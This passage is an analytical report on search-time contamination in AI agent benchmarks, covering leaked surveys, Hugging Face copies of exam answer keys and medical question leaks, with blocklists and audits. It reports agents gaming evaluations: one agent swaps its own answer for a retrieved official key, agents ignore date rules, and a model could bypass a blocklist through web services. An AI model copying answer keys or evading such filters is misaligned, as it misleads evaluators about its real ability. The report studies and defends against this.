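The published averages of the 1-to-5 ratings appear to give both agents equal weight, so the change in the mix of agents shouldn't affect them. Qwen's mean rating stayed at 3.15, and Gemini's fell from 3.71 to 3.66. But Gemini's second mean is based on 14 reports from six of the ten disciplines, so a moderate effect is still possible.

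Li and colleagues had far more answers to compare. Each question has up to eight grading items, such as whether the answer mentions a particular finding or cites a particular paper. A judge model rates how fully the answer covers each item, from 0 to 4. Coverage is the average rating as a percentage of the maximum. The table covers the eight ready-made search agents.

| Agent | Coverage without leakage | Coverage with leakage | Difference (points) | Answers citing the source |
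|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with feedback | 57.57% | 61.54% | +4.0 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | 68.30% | 71.27% | +3.0 | 30% |
| o4-mini deep research | 71.85% | 74.82% | +3.0 | 28% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 65.30% | 67.81% | +2.5 | 27% |
| Sonar reasoning | 64.21% | 64.77% | +0.6 | 22% |
| Sonar deep research | 75.51% | 74.46% | −1.1 | 21% |
| Sonar | 58.84% | 57.50% | −1.3 | 18% |
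| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 68.54% | 66.91% | −1.6 | 2% |

The paper's text reports that coverage was higher with leakage in eight of 13 systems and lower in five, but its full results show five higher and eight lower. The full results are probably right, because they fit the overall scores. For example, Claude's two coverage figures, weighted 70 to 30, give 69.19%, and its reported overall coverage is 69.18%.

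Five of the eight decreases came from the models without search, which couldn't have opened the survey during the test, so the correction matters less than it seems to. Among the search agents, leaked answers scored higher in five cases and lower in three, with an average difference of +1.1 points. The four agents with the highest leakage rates also had the four largest gains.

*TaxoBench* measures recall, the share of the papers a survey cites that an agent finds. A survey doesn't cite itself, so listing it earns no credit. When the researchers removed all 119 retrievals of the surveys, recall stayed the same, and they calculated that precision could change by less than 0.11 percentage points. This check doesn't address the more serious concern that an agent opened the survey and copied its reference list, because the copied papers would still count with the survey's title removed.

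The low scores are better evidence against wholesale copying. Qwen listed the source survey most often but found only 4.35% of the expert-chosen papers, while o3 listed it least often and found the most, 20.92%. An agent that copied the reference list would have found nearly all of them. Qwen's prompt restricted it to papers on arXiv, but that is unlikely to explain such a low figure. Retrieval accuracy was also low, below 4%, on the survey tasks in *ADRA-Bank*, which ask for the complete bibliography. Agents may still have taken a few papers from the source or used it to choose their search terms.

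### Why a leak may add so little

The gain is uncertain partly because the grading may not reward what the agent copied. The judge in the test by Guo and colleagues scored qualities such as broad scope, clear structure and critical insight. A capable model can produce these without the matching survey, and reproducing that survey earns nothing extra.

The content ratings were also too unreliable to reveal a small gain, so a change of 0.03 means very little. When a second judge model rated four of the systems, its content ranking correlated at only 0.34 with the first judge's. For computer science surveys, the judge's ranking correlated at just 0.10 with that of human experts.

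Li and colleagues' grading items are closer to the source, but only about 61% of them came from the survey. A model wrote the rest from the question alone. Answers were also limited to 250 words. When the researchers dropped the limit for 225 questions, coverage by Perplexity's deep research agent rose from 76.2% to 85.3%, and its answers averaged 1,431 words. An agent limited to 250 words may have no room for most of what it reads in a survey, so leakage could matter more in full-length reports.

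Agents may also make poor use of the survey once they have it. Its reference list should help most with citation items, the grading items that require a specific paper. Yet Perplexity's deep research agent, which had the highest coverage of any system, fully met fewer than 11% of these. Citation items make up only 8.3% of the total, so if reading the survey raised success on them by 20 points, overall coverage would rise by less than two points. Comparing leaked and clean answers on citation items alone would be a more sensitive test.

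Comparing the scores of leaked and clean answers can hide a gain from leakage, because the two groups answer different questions. Suppose an agent scores 70% on popular topics, where it finds enough papers without opening the survey. On obscure topics it would score 60% without the survey, but it opens the survey and gains eight points. The leaked answers then average 68% and the clean ones 70%, so leakage appears to lower scores even though it raised them.

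Results from the models without search suggest that something like this happened. All five scored 1.6 to 7.1 points lower when they cited the source survey. They couldn't open the survey during the test, so it can't have distracted them. Probably the questions were harder, or the models cited a survey when they knew little else.

Claude Sonnet 4's results show how much this could matter. Without search, its answers that cited the source scored 3.2 points lower than its other answers, but with search they scored 3.0 points higher. If the questions on which it cited the source were equally hard in both tests, access to the survey added about six points, twice the gain in the table. This estimate is rough because the model cited the source on different questions in the two tests, and rarely did so without search.

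Undetected leaks also make the comparison less reliable. All three audits relied on finding the survey's title in the agent's output. If an agent paraphrased the survey without naming it, its answer counted as clean and raised the clean average. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their audit would also miss an agent that used the survey to find its primary sources. The automatic checks can also count an answer as leaked when the agent cited the survey but hardly used it.

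### Why a date rule in the prompt cannot prove leakage harmless

The date limit in the *ADRA-Bank* prompt, meant to exclude papers published after the source, changed retrieval accuracy by only 0.09 points. Suppose agents follow the limit in a share *c* of runs, and losing the later papers lowers their score by *d* points in those runs. The average score then falls by about *c* × *d*. A result near zero could mean that *d* is small, as the researchers concluded, or that *c* is small because agents mostly ignored the limit. If the true loss were ten points but agents obeyed in only one run out of 20, the average would fall by half a point, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

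Agents may not follow such rules. Li and colleagues also gave systems a cutoff date, and about 30% of the sources the systems cited were newer than that date. Without a test that left out the date, we can't tell whether the rule reduced this share. Coverage differed by only about 1.3% on average between answers that broke the rule and answers that followed it, but the two groups again answered different questions.

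The result from *ADRA-Bank* would be easier to interpret with a count of the later papers agents cited in each condition. If agents cited far fewer of them under the date limit and still scored the same, the papers probably didn't matter much. If the number hardly changed, we couldn't learn anything about their effect from the test.

A date rule also does little to keep an agent away from the source itself. In their test, Li and colleagues set the cutoff at the source survey's publication date, so an agent could cite the survey without breaking the rule. In *ADRA-Bank*, the tasks made from ordinary research papers treat the source paper as the correct result, and agents found it 62% to 76% of the time. On the survey tasks, however, retrieving the source could reveal the bibliography.

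*TaxoBench* later tried a rule aimed more directly at copying. The researchers re-ran the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, replaced the survey's title with a neutral description of the topic, and told the agents not to copy existing surveys. Recall ranged from 20.89% to 25.14%, close to or slightly above o3's earlier result. Because the models and the topic description changed along with the instruction, the instruction's effect on recall can't be isolated.

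### A comparison that could measure the gain

Guo and colleagues suggest using topics from after the models' training cutoff, but a search agent could still find the reference survey if it has been published.

A more direct test would compare the same systems with and without access to the source surveys. Li and colleagues have already removed the surveys for the five systems whose search software they wrote. They could rerun those systems on the same questions with the surveys left in. Only access to the surveys would change, so the difference in coverage would show how much it helped.

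The ready-made agents are harder to test, but Claude's search tool accepts a blocklist. Claude cited the source survey on roughly 1,125 questions. The full test cost about $450 with Claude, so rerunning those questions once with the survey blocked and once with it available would cost around $270. The researchers would have to block every known copy of each survey, because the same paper is often on a journal's site, a preprint server and a university website.

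## Answer keys on a dataset site: Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA

In 2025, Han and colleagues tested the same agents on the same questions with and without a leaking source, a comparison the survey benchmarks lack. They worked at Scale AI, a data company that had helped create Humanity's Last Exam, and tested three agents from Perplexity. The agents sometimes retrieved copies of the benchmarks with their answers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. Few questions were affected, so the leak probably added only about half a point to the score on Humanity's Last Exam.

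### What counted as a leak

Han and colleagues formally define search-time contamination to include any retrieved clue derived from the test set, so it would cover a blog post that works through a test question without giving the answer. Their abstract describes a narrower case, a page that contains both the question (or a near-duplicate) and its answer, and they measured a still narrower one.

The researchers ran Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research through Perplexity's API between mid-May and mid-June 2025. They used the same prompts as for models without web access, so presumably nothing told the agents to avoid copies of the benchmark. For each question, they logged the address of every source the agent retrieved. A short program then searched for addresses containing both "huggingface" and a form of the benchmark's name: "hle", "gpqa" or one of three spellings of "simpleqa".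 They counted a question as contaminated if any address matched.

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (questions) | 84 of 2,500 (3.36%) | 86 of 2,497 (3.44%) | 80 of 2,379 (3.36%) |
| SimpleQA (questions) | 52 of 4,326 (1.20%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.11%) | 43 of 4,326 (0.99%) |
| GPQA (runs) | 42 of 1,792 (2.34%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.90%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.15%) |

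Han and colleagues give a figure of about 3% for all three benchmarks, which fits Humanity's Last Exam, but the rate on SimpleQA was only about a third of that. On GPQA, they ran each of the 448 questions four times and counted contaminated runs rather than questions, so Sonar Deep Research's 74 contaminated runs could come from as few as 19 questions.

A program this simple could count an unrelated Hugging Face page as a copy of the exam, because the letters "hle" also occur in "ashley" and "athlete". It would also miss a real copy named "humanitys-last-exam" and any copy on another site. Wang and colleagues point out that a Hugging Face page may also hold a benchmark's questions without the answers. In their own study, which used medical questions, they compared the text of each retrieved page with the question and had a model judge whether the page revealed the answer.

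Perplexity suited the experiment because its API lets testers block sites, permit only chosen sites and filter pages by date. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but those agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If they are right, the leakage rate depends on the search tool as much as on the model, and Perplexity's rates are a poor guide to other companies' agents.

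### Restricted datasets with public copies

Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were both gated on Hugging Face, so users needed access before they could see the data. The exam's creators also ask people not to share or re-upload it, in a notice that appears on Awesome Papers' *HLE*, an index page. Like a prompt rule, the notice depends on everyone choosing to follow it, and the page lists 34,984 downloads of the dataset. The agents found ungated copies that third parties had uploaded.

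Both datasets had another safeguard, a canary string, which is a unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that AI developers can find those files and remove them from training data. A search filter could in principle look for the same string. But some people who re-uploaded the exam and GPQA had removed it, so neither method would catch their copies.

In one logged case, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam. It then found an ungated upload with the official answer, compared the two answers, and submitted the official one.

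### Why the contaminated questions needed a second run

To estimate the effect of contamination across a benchmark, Han and colleagues first compared accuracy on contaminated and uncontaminated questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, about seven points above their accuracy on the rest, while Sonar Deep Research scored only 1.3 points higher on the contaminated questions. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions, and in some cases did slightly worse.

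As in the survey tests, these gaps mix the effect of the leak with the difficulty of the questions. For example, a rare technical term in a question may lead a search engine to both the copy of the answer key and a good textbook page. The agent would do well on that question even if it ignored the copy.

The researchers therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Since the questions were the same, their difficulty could not explain the drop, so it confirmed that the copies had helped.

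In the rerun, Sonar Deep Research's accuracy also fell on GPQA, although the first comparison had shown no benefit from the leak. The contaminated questions were probably harder than average, which hid the gain.

### From the rerun to an estimate of score inflation

The drop on contaminated questions is not the same as the inflation of the whole score. Let *p* be the share of questions that leaked, *A* the accuracy on those questions with access to the copies, *B* the accuracy on the same questions with the copies blocked, and *C* the accuracy on all other questions. If blocking has no effect on the other questions, then

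Score with access = *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*

Score when blocked = *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*

Inflation = *p*(*A* − *B*)

For Humanity's Last Exam, *p* was about 0.034 and *A* − *B* about 15 points, so the inflation was 0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points, or about 13 extra correct answers out of 2,500. The 15 points is a rounded overall figure, so the result for any one agent is rough.

By the same formula, the inflation can't exceed *p*, which it would reach only if an agent got every contaminated question right with the copies and every one wrong without them. Detected copies on Hugging Face could therefore have added at most 3.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.2 on SimpleQA and 4.2 on GPQA.

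False positives in the address matching have little effect on this estimate. Flagging an unrelated page raises *p*, but blocking that page shouldn't change the answer, so the average drop falls in proportion and the product stays about the same.

Missed leaks are more serious, and they make the estimate too low in two ways. Any copy the program didn't recognise is left out of *p*. Also, when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, an agent could still find the same answer on another site, which would keep *B* high and make the leak look less useful than it was.

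The block can also make the estimate too high. Hugging Face hosts models, software libraries and many other datasets, and some of these pages could legitimately help with a question about machine learning. An agent that loses them may do worse for reasons unrelated to the answer key.

Chance also affects the scores, because an agent can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose one answer in ten switches between right and wrong at random, equally often in each direction. This would typically change the total by about three answers over 84 questions, well below the 13 or so that the block removed. Over all 2,500 questions, the change would typically be about 16 answers, which is more than the leak's effect. Rerunning only the contaminated questions can therefore detect an effect that chance could hide in a comparison of two full scores. Running those questions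 twice with the site unblocked would show how large the random variation is.

### Five search settings

The rerun blocked copies on only one site. To look for other sources of contamination, Han and colleagues ran the agents on the benchmarks under five settings.

| Setting | What the agent could search | What the setting helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Everything Perplexity returns | The ordinary score |
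| No search | Nothing | What the model can answer unaided |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | How much of the score depends on that site |
| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | How far an agent could get with that site's copies |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | How much depends on later pages, including copies |

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled its score on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on both benchmarks, but far less than removing search altogether.

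Han and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the useful evidence, and so of the potential contamination, is on other sites. The claim about useful evidence follows from the numbers. But an agent can gain from a relevant journal article as well as from a leaked answer on a forum, and comparing these two settings doesn't show which caused the gain.

When agents could search only Hugging Face, they scored well below their results with the date cutoff. This suggests that the copies were hard to find, since an agent that reliably reached the answer key should have scored close to 100%.

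For the date cutoff, the researchers excluded pages published on or after the day each benchmark was released. Copies of a benchmark and discussions of its answers should not exist before then. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below the default, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam, but stayed well above the scores without search. A good deal of the help that agents got from the web therefore came from pages that were older than the benchmarks and can't have been derived from them.

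The lost part of the score is harder to interpret. Some of it may have come from copies of the answer key outside Hugging Face. But the cutoff also removes every ordinary page written since the release, and a newer page may explain an old fact more clearly or rank higher in a search. SimpleQA's questions can be answered without knowledge from after 2023, but an agent could still find the answers on a page written in 2025. Perplexity's filter also relies on page dates, which may be missing or wrong.

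GPQA scores barely changed in any of the five settings. Han and colleagues conclude that the models could answer most of its questions without the web, which fits the benchmark's aim of being "Google-proof". The stable scores are consistent with Sonar Deep Research's drop in the blocked rerun. Even if the agent lost 15 points on its 74 contaminated runs, its total score would fall by only about 0.6 points, too little to notice.

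### Layers of filtering and an audit

Han and colleagues think no single filter is enough, so they recommend several imperfect layers, where one can catch what another misses. Search filters would exclude known sites before the agent sees them. Auditors would then search the retrieved text for the exact test questions, and people or language models would read the trajectories for signs of copying.

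They also want developers to publish their filters, their audit methods and the scores that remain after filtering and auditing. For open agents, they recommend releasing complete trajectories so that outsiders can check them. Although they acknowledge that published search logs can spread a benchmark's answers further, they released their own logs and blacked out the answer in the example they printed.

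Another recommendation is to test search agents on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp, since benchmarks of expert knowledge were never meant to measure how well an agent finds information. That is a good reason to switch benchmarks, but switching doesn't stop leaks, because copies of BrowseComp's answers are online too.

*JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, used a fuller audit. It told agents in the prompt not to use answer keys or solutions from exam-preparation schools. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then checked a shortened record of every attempt, including 11,556 with one harness and 24,196 from a comparison of harnesses. An attempt scored zero if the agent had opened such material, or if its final answer matched one shown in a search snippet.

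The researchers describe cases where the answer appeared in a snippet although none of the agent's queries had looked for an answer key. They found no evidence of deliberate cheating, but gave these attempts zero because the agent had still received the answer. Leakage through snippets was only a plausible guess in the Wikipedia test, but here it is recorded in the trajectories, and it happened even when agents obeyed the prompt.

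An address check like the one Han and colleagues used would miss such a case unless the result came from a listed site. The audit could also miss an answer in the middle of a long page, because Luna received only the first 1,500 and last 500 characters of each tool output.

### Whether later reports disclose a blocklist

The Perplexity agents in this study date from mid-2025, and the half-point estimate may not hold for newer ones. An agent that searches for longer may find more copies, which raises *p*. But newer models also answer more questions unaided, which raises *B* and limits how much a copy can add. An agent that would get 65% of the contaminated questions right anyway can gain at most 35 points on them. Han and colleagues also asked for several of the Hugging Face copies to be removed or gated, so the same agents might now have a different leakage rate.

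Some laboratories have since adopted the practices that the study recommends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, includes the full blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam with tools. When the model searches or opens pages, the harness refuses any address that contains one of the list's 27 patterns. This can remove useful pages, because one pattern, "hf.co", is a short address for Hugging Face but also blocks every site whose name ends in "hf.com".

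Anthropic also had another Claude model review every transcript, checked the flagged ones by hand, and marked answers as wrong if the agent had taken them from a source that discussed the exam. On February 17, Anthropic lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more leaks that both the blocklist and the first review had missed.

Marking leaked answers wrong is stricter than rerunning those questions with the source blocked. It removes *pA* from the score, while the rerun removes only *p*(*A* − *B*). The difference, *pB*, is the credit for questions that the agent could have answered without the leak.

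By September, the blocklist in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had grown to 73 entries. Seven appear to be mirrors of Hugging Face. Han and colleagues' program would have missed five of these because their addresses don't contain "huggingface". The list also covers web archives, a translation service and code search engines, which can all show a blocked page's content under a different address. The February list blocked the exam's own paper on arXiv, but the September list contains no arXiv address, so an agent could open that paper unless another filter stopped it.

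Anthropic also stopped the model from opening web addresses it had made up. In internal tests, a model that was allowed to open them could run its own code through public web services and make any web request, which would let it get around a blocklist.

Anthropic's disclosure is unusually detailed. *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, compiled by the video-call company Zoom, marks each agent whose developer has mentioned some kind of filtering. As of July 23, 2026, 29 of the 39 agents tested on the full exam had the mark, including nine of the top ten. Zoom warns that the mark doesn't mean the filter worked well, and that an agent without the mark may still have used a filter. An agent also gets the mark if its developer mentioned filtering only for an earlier version.

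Small leaks can matter on this leaderboard because 19 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring scores differ by half a point or less. Zoom still lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% and its own agent at 53.0%, although Anthropic's correction makes the two scores equal.

Other published scores come with less information. According to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, an index of reported results, DeepSeek reported scores of 60.0% with tools and 42.7% without for an August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but didn't describe the tools in its model card. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 17-point gain came from research and how much, if any, came from finding copies of the exam.

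OpenRouter's *HLE* compares search services on the exam's 2,158 text-only questions. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, runs the test on the live web with each service's usual settings and doesn't mention a blocklist. In its best result, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search answered 65 of 84 questions correctly (77.4%). OpenRouter expects its scores to be lower than those on agent leaderboards because its models get only search excerpts and can't open pages. Yet this score is well above the best on Zoom's text-only list, 55.5%. Leakage could produce such a result, but so could a newer model or a lucky sample.

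OpenRouter warns that models may have memorised the public questions, but argues that its comparisons of search services are still fair because it tests each one with the same model. Using the same model controls for training contamination but not for search-time contamination, since one service may return copies of the answer key that another doesn't. Perplexity's search, which led Han and colleagues' agents to Hugging Face, came first in OpenRouter's tests with Claude Opus 5. It may just be a better search service. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own search did equally well at the largest search budget. OpenRouter could check whether leaked answers affected the results by rerunning the questions with the known copies blocked for every service.

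## Medical exam questions: when finding the question is not finding the answer

Medical exam questions appear on many flashcard sites, forums and revision pages, so a search agent taking such an exam may find the answers there. Wang and colleagues gave 6,803 of these questions to Tongyi Deep Research. For 618 of them, about 9%, it retrieved the question together with its correct answer, and it got 94% of those right. When it found only the question, it often did worse than usual.

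The questions came from six sets. MedQA uses the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA uses Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, and Medbullets uses practice questions that a revision site posted on social media. MedXpertQA is harder and gives ten options per question. The other two sets are the medical part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and HLE-149, which is 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam that had passed an audit for errors.

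### Three levels of contamination

Where Han and colleagues checked only addresses, Wang and colleagues also examined the text of the pages, and they distinguish three levels of severity.

The mildest of the three kinds of leakage is benchmark metadata leakage, where a search returns an address that suggests a benchmark or exam site, whether or not the agent opens the page. In question-context leakage, the retrieved text contains the question's wording, or the specific material behind it, but not the correct answer. In explicit answer leakage, the text contains both the question and the correct answer, as in a copy of an answer key. All three can occur in one run. For example, a search may list a flashcard site where one page shows only the question and another also gives the answer.

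Wang and colleagues classify the source article as question context, which understates how much some articles reveal. In the invented lighthouse example, the encyclopedia article gives both the builder and the material, so an agent can read the whole answer there. The article would still count only as question context because it doesn't pair the answer with the question.

### How the detectors work

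To detect benchmark metadata, a program compares each address in the search results with a list of patterns. The list includes dataset hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub, study sites such as Quizlet, the names of the benchmarks, and the words "quiz", "question" and "test". If the program matches "test" anywhere in an address, it will also flag ordinary medical pages with "gastrointestinal" in their addresses, because that word contains "test".

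For question context, the program finds the longest unbroken run of characters that the question and the retrieved text share, and divides its length by the length of the question:

Overlap = |LCS(*q*, *d*)| / |*q*|

Here *q* is the question, *d* is the retrieved text and LCS is their longest common substring. If a page repeats 450 consecutive characters of a 500-character question, the overlap is 0.9. This measure finds copies of a question, but it will miss most source articles, because they rarely share long runs of text with the questions people write from them. The counts for question context are therefore a poor measure of how often the agent found source articles.

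To check for explicit answers, a second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the retrieved text alongside the question and the correct answer. It was told to report a leak only if the text contained long verbatim passages from the question and paired them with the correct answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age didn't count, and neither did a clinical guideline that a reader could use to work out the answer.

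The researchers checked this judge by hand on two question sets. On MedQA, about 95% of its 39 detections were correct. On the first 160 Medbullets questions, all of its detections were correct, and it found 83.3% of the leaks that human annotators found. That recall figure rests on very few cases. The judge made only ten detections in the whole Medbullets test, so 83.3% must mean five of six leaks or ten of 12. The researchers did not measure how many leaks it missed on MedMCQA, where most leaks occurred.

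The published counts also have no category for pages that state the answer explicitly but whose addresses don't match the pattern list, so the totals may miss some leaks.

### How often the agent found the answers

The table shows how many questions had each kind of leak at least once. A question can count in more than one column.

| Question set | Questions | Benchmark metadata | Question context | Explicit answer |
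|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 1,556 (74.5%) | 298 | 507 (24.3%) |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 162 (29.8%) | 16 | 42 (7.7%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 95 (31.9%) | 12 | 9 (3.0%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 401 (31.5%) | 27 | 34 (2.7%) |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 72 (48.3%) | 5 | 3 (2.0%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 994 (40.6%) | 1 | 23 (0.9%) |

MedMCQA accounts for 82% of the explicit answers. MedQA is two years older but leaked far less, which doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' suggestion that older benchmarks leak more because websites have had longer to copy them. The agent took about 16 turns per question on MedMCQA and fewer than seven on MedQA, which may explain part of the difference, because a longer search gives it more chances to come across a copy.

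A single search can find some of these answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) entered the first 150 characters of 513 MMLU questions into a search engine and examined the top five snippets. For 25.3% of the questions, the snippets contained the text of the correct answer. Because a short answer can appear by coincidence, the paper flagged a question only if the snippets also contained more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, which left 13.8% of the questions. It flagged five of the nine questions in anatomy, a subject also included in the agent test.

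### What each kind of page did for accuracy

The next table shows the agent's final accuracy, grouped by the most revealing material it found. The number of questions is in brackets for groups with fewer than 50.

| Question set | No leak detected | Metadata only | Question context, no answer | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 90.2% | 84.4% | 61.7% | 94.9% |
| MMLU (medical) | 94.2% | 94.7% | 100% (6) | 97.6% (42) |
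| Medbullets | 74.4% | 80.3% | 60.0% (5) | 88.9% (9) |
| MedQA | 92.8% | 88.0% | 68.8% (16) | 97.1% (34) |
| HLE-149 | 20.8% | 27.3% | 0% (3) | 100% (3) |
| MedXpertQA | 37.6% | 44.3% | None | 73.9% (23) |

Metadata alone made no consistent difference. With a suspicious address, accuracy was higher on four sets and lower on two. We would expect this from a detector that flags so many ordinary pages, and even a real benchmark address does little to help an agent that never reads the answer there.

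On four of the five sets where the agent found a question without its answer, accuracy was lower in those runs. Seeing the question is unlikely to be the cause. Runs in which the agent later found the answer too were counted in the last column, so the question-context column includes only runs in which it never found the answer. These were probably harder questions on which the agent searched for a long time.

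Accuracy was clearly higher when explicit answers were present. The difference was largest on the hardest sets, HLE-149 and MedXpertQA, where the agent could answer few questions by itself. On MedQA, it already got about nine in ten right, so a leaked answer could improve accuracy only slightly.

### What happened when an answer appeared

The trajectories include the agent's tentative answers, so Wang and colleagues could compare its tentative answer on the turn when a leak occurred with the one it gave a turn later. On MedMCQA, the agent found explicit answers on 769 turns, including repeat finds of the same answer. Its accuracy rose from 19% on those turns to 79% on the next.

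This 60-point rise overstates how much the agent learned, because a turn without a prediction counts as wrong. With web search switched off, the same agent answered 72% of the MedMCQA questions correctly. So in many of the 81% of cases counted as wrong before the leak, it probably hadn't committed to an answer yet.

Some websites list the options in a different order from the benchmark, so an agent that copies the letter of the answer can choose the wrong option. The agent sometimes noticed this and corrected itself after another turn or two. On Medbullets, it encountered ten explicit answers, and its prediction on the next turn was right in eight of those cases. It ended up answering eight of the nine affected questions correctly.

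Accuracy fell on all six sets in the turn after a search returned benchmark metadata. On MedQA, it dropped from 48% to 31%. The agent may have stopped offering tentative answers while it opened the pages it had found.

#### Hazard ratios in plain words

To measure how quickly the agent reached a correct answer, Wang and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers apply to the time until an event such as recovery or death. Here the event is the agent's first correct prediction, and its turns serve as the clock. The model is

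*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(β₁*x*₁(*t*) + β₂*x*₂(*t*) + β₃*x*₃(*t*))

The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the chance that the agent reaches a correct answer on turn *t*, given that it hasn't reached one before. With no contamination, this chance is *h*₀(*t*). The three *x* terms stand for leaks of metadata, question context and explicit answers. Each is 0 until that kind of leak has occurred and 1 from then on. Each kind of leak multiplies the hazard by exp(β), its hazard ratio.

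In *Treatment effect measures for culture conversion endpoints in phase IIb tuberculosis treatment*, the hazard ratio compares two similar patients who still test positive, one on the new treatment and one on the old. It is how many times as likely the patient on the new treatment is to turn negative on a given day. Similarly, a hazard ratio of 2.27 for explicit answers on MedMCQA means that an agent still without a correct answer is 2.27 times as likely to reach one on the next turn if it has seen a leaked answer.

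The hazard ratio of 2.27 compares rates of success at each moment, so it does not mean the agent is 2.27 times as likely to succeed overall. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* warns that readers often confuse hazard ratios with ratios of total risk. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer on each turn. Its chance of succeeding within ten turns is about 40%. If a leak makes the chance per turn 2.27 times as high, or 11.35%, the chance within ten turns rises to about 70%, which is 1.75 times as high.

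| Question set | Hazard ratio for explicit answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-149 | 8.92 | 2.46 to 32.35 |
| MedQA | 4.21 | 2.89 to 6.13 |
| MedXpertQA | 2.49 | 1.53 to 4.05 |
| MedMCQA | 2.27 | 2.03 to 2.53 |
| MMLU (medical) | 2.21 | 1.54 to 3.18 |
| Medbullets | 2.20 | 0.99 to 4.86 |

The highest ratio is the least certain because it comes from five explicit answers on three questions. The ratio for Medbullets just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The most precise estimate is for MedMCQA, where an explicit answer roughly doubled the rate.

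For metadata, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six sets. For question context, it was significantly below 1 on MedQA and MedMCQA and not significantly different from 1 on the others. These low ratios may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than such pages slowing the agent down, because difficult questions take more turns and so give the agent more time to come across a suspicious address. The same bias could make the ratios for explicit answers too low.

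Finding the question made the agent more likely to find the answer later. On four of the five sets with enough data to test this, the hazard of finding an explicit answer was 2.5 to 6.7 times as high once the agent had seen the question. An agent that has found one page with an exam question is probably close to other pages from the same exam.

### Where the 4% comes from

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing HLE-149 as the example. They don't show the calculation, but the agent scored 24.83% on the whole set and 20.78% on the 77 questions with no suspicious address, and the difference of 4.05 points matches their figure.

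The agent got 16 of those 77 questions right and 21 of the other 72. If the two groups were equally hard and the addresses made no difference, it should have got about 15 of the 72 right. The subtraction counts the six extra correct answers as the effect of contamination.

However, the agent found explicit answers for only three questions. It answered all three correctly, so finding those answers added at most three correct responses, or 2.0 points. Suspicious addresses could explain the other half of the 4% only if they helped even when the agent found no answer there. Chance is a simpler explanation, since two equally difficult groups of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in four.

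The subtraction works only if the questions with and without a suspicious address are equally hard. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but their results on the other sets are evidence against it. The table shows the result of the same subtraction for all six sets, next to the most that the detected explicit answers could have added to the agent's score. That limit assumes the agent would have got all of those questions wrong without the leak.

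| Question set | Overall score minus score without a suspicious address | Most that explicit answers could have added |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-149 | +4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| MedXpertQA | +3.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Medbullets | +1.8 points | 2.7 points |
| MMLU (medical) | +0.6 points | 7.5 points |
| MedQA | −1.5 points | 2.6 points |
| MedMCQA | −2.9 points | 23.0 points |

On MedMCQA, the agent found explicit answers to almost a quarter of the questions, yet the subtraction suggests that contamination lowered its score by nearly three points. On MedXpertQA, the same subtraction suggests that contamination raised the score by three points, although explicit answers can account for at most 0.7 points. The method seems to measure mainly which questions lead an agent to suspicious web addresses.

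The 4% may therefore be too high for HLE-149 and too low for MedMCQA. As in the study by Han and colleagues, the inflation is the share of questions that leaked times the accuracy the leak added on them. The agent got 94.9% of the 507 leaked MedMCQA questions right. If it would otherwise have scored 84.4% on them, as it did on questions where only an address matched, the leak added about 2.5 points to the whole score. If it would have scored 72.5%, its result on the full set without search, the leak added about 5.4 points.

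Rerunning those 507 questions with the answer articles blocked would measure the leak, which is so far only a guess. Another check needs no new runs, because the researchers have already run the agent on every question with search switched off. They could compare its answers to the same 507 questions with and without search, which would remove the difference in difficulty. But this would probably overstate the leak, since switching off search also removes the legitimate pages.

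### Gemini found 60 answers and gained two points

Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. They had no full trajectories to inspect, so they matched each question against the pages the agent had visited and confirmed by hand that the pages gave the answer.

| Agent | Questions whose answer the agent found | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
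|---|---|---|---|
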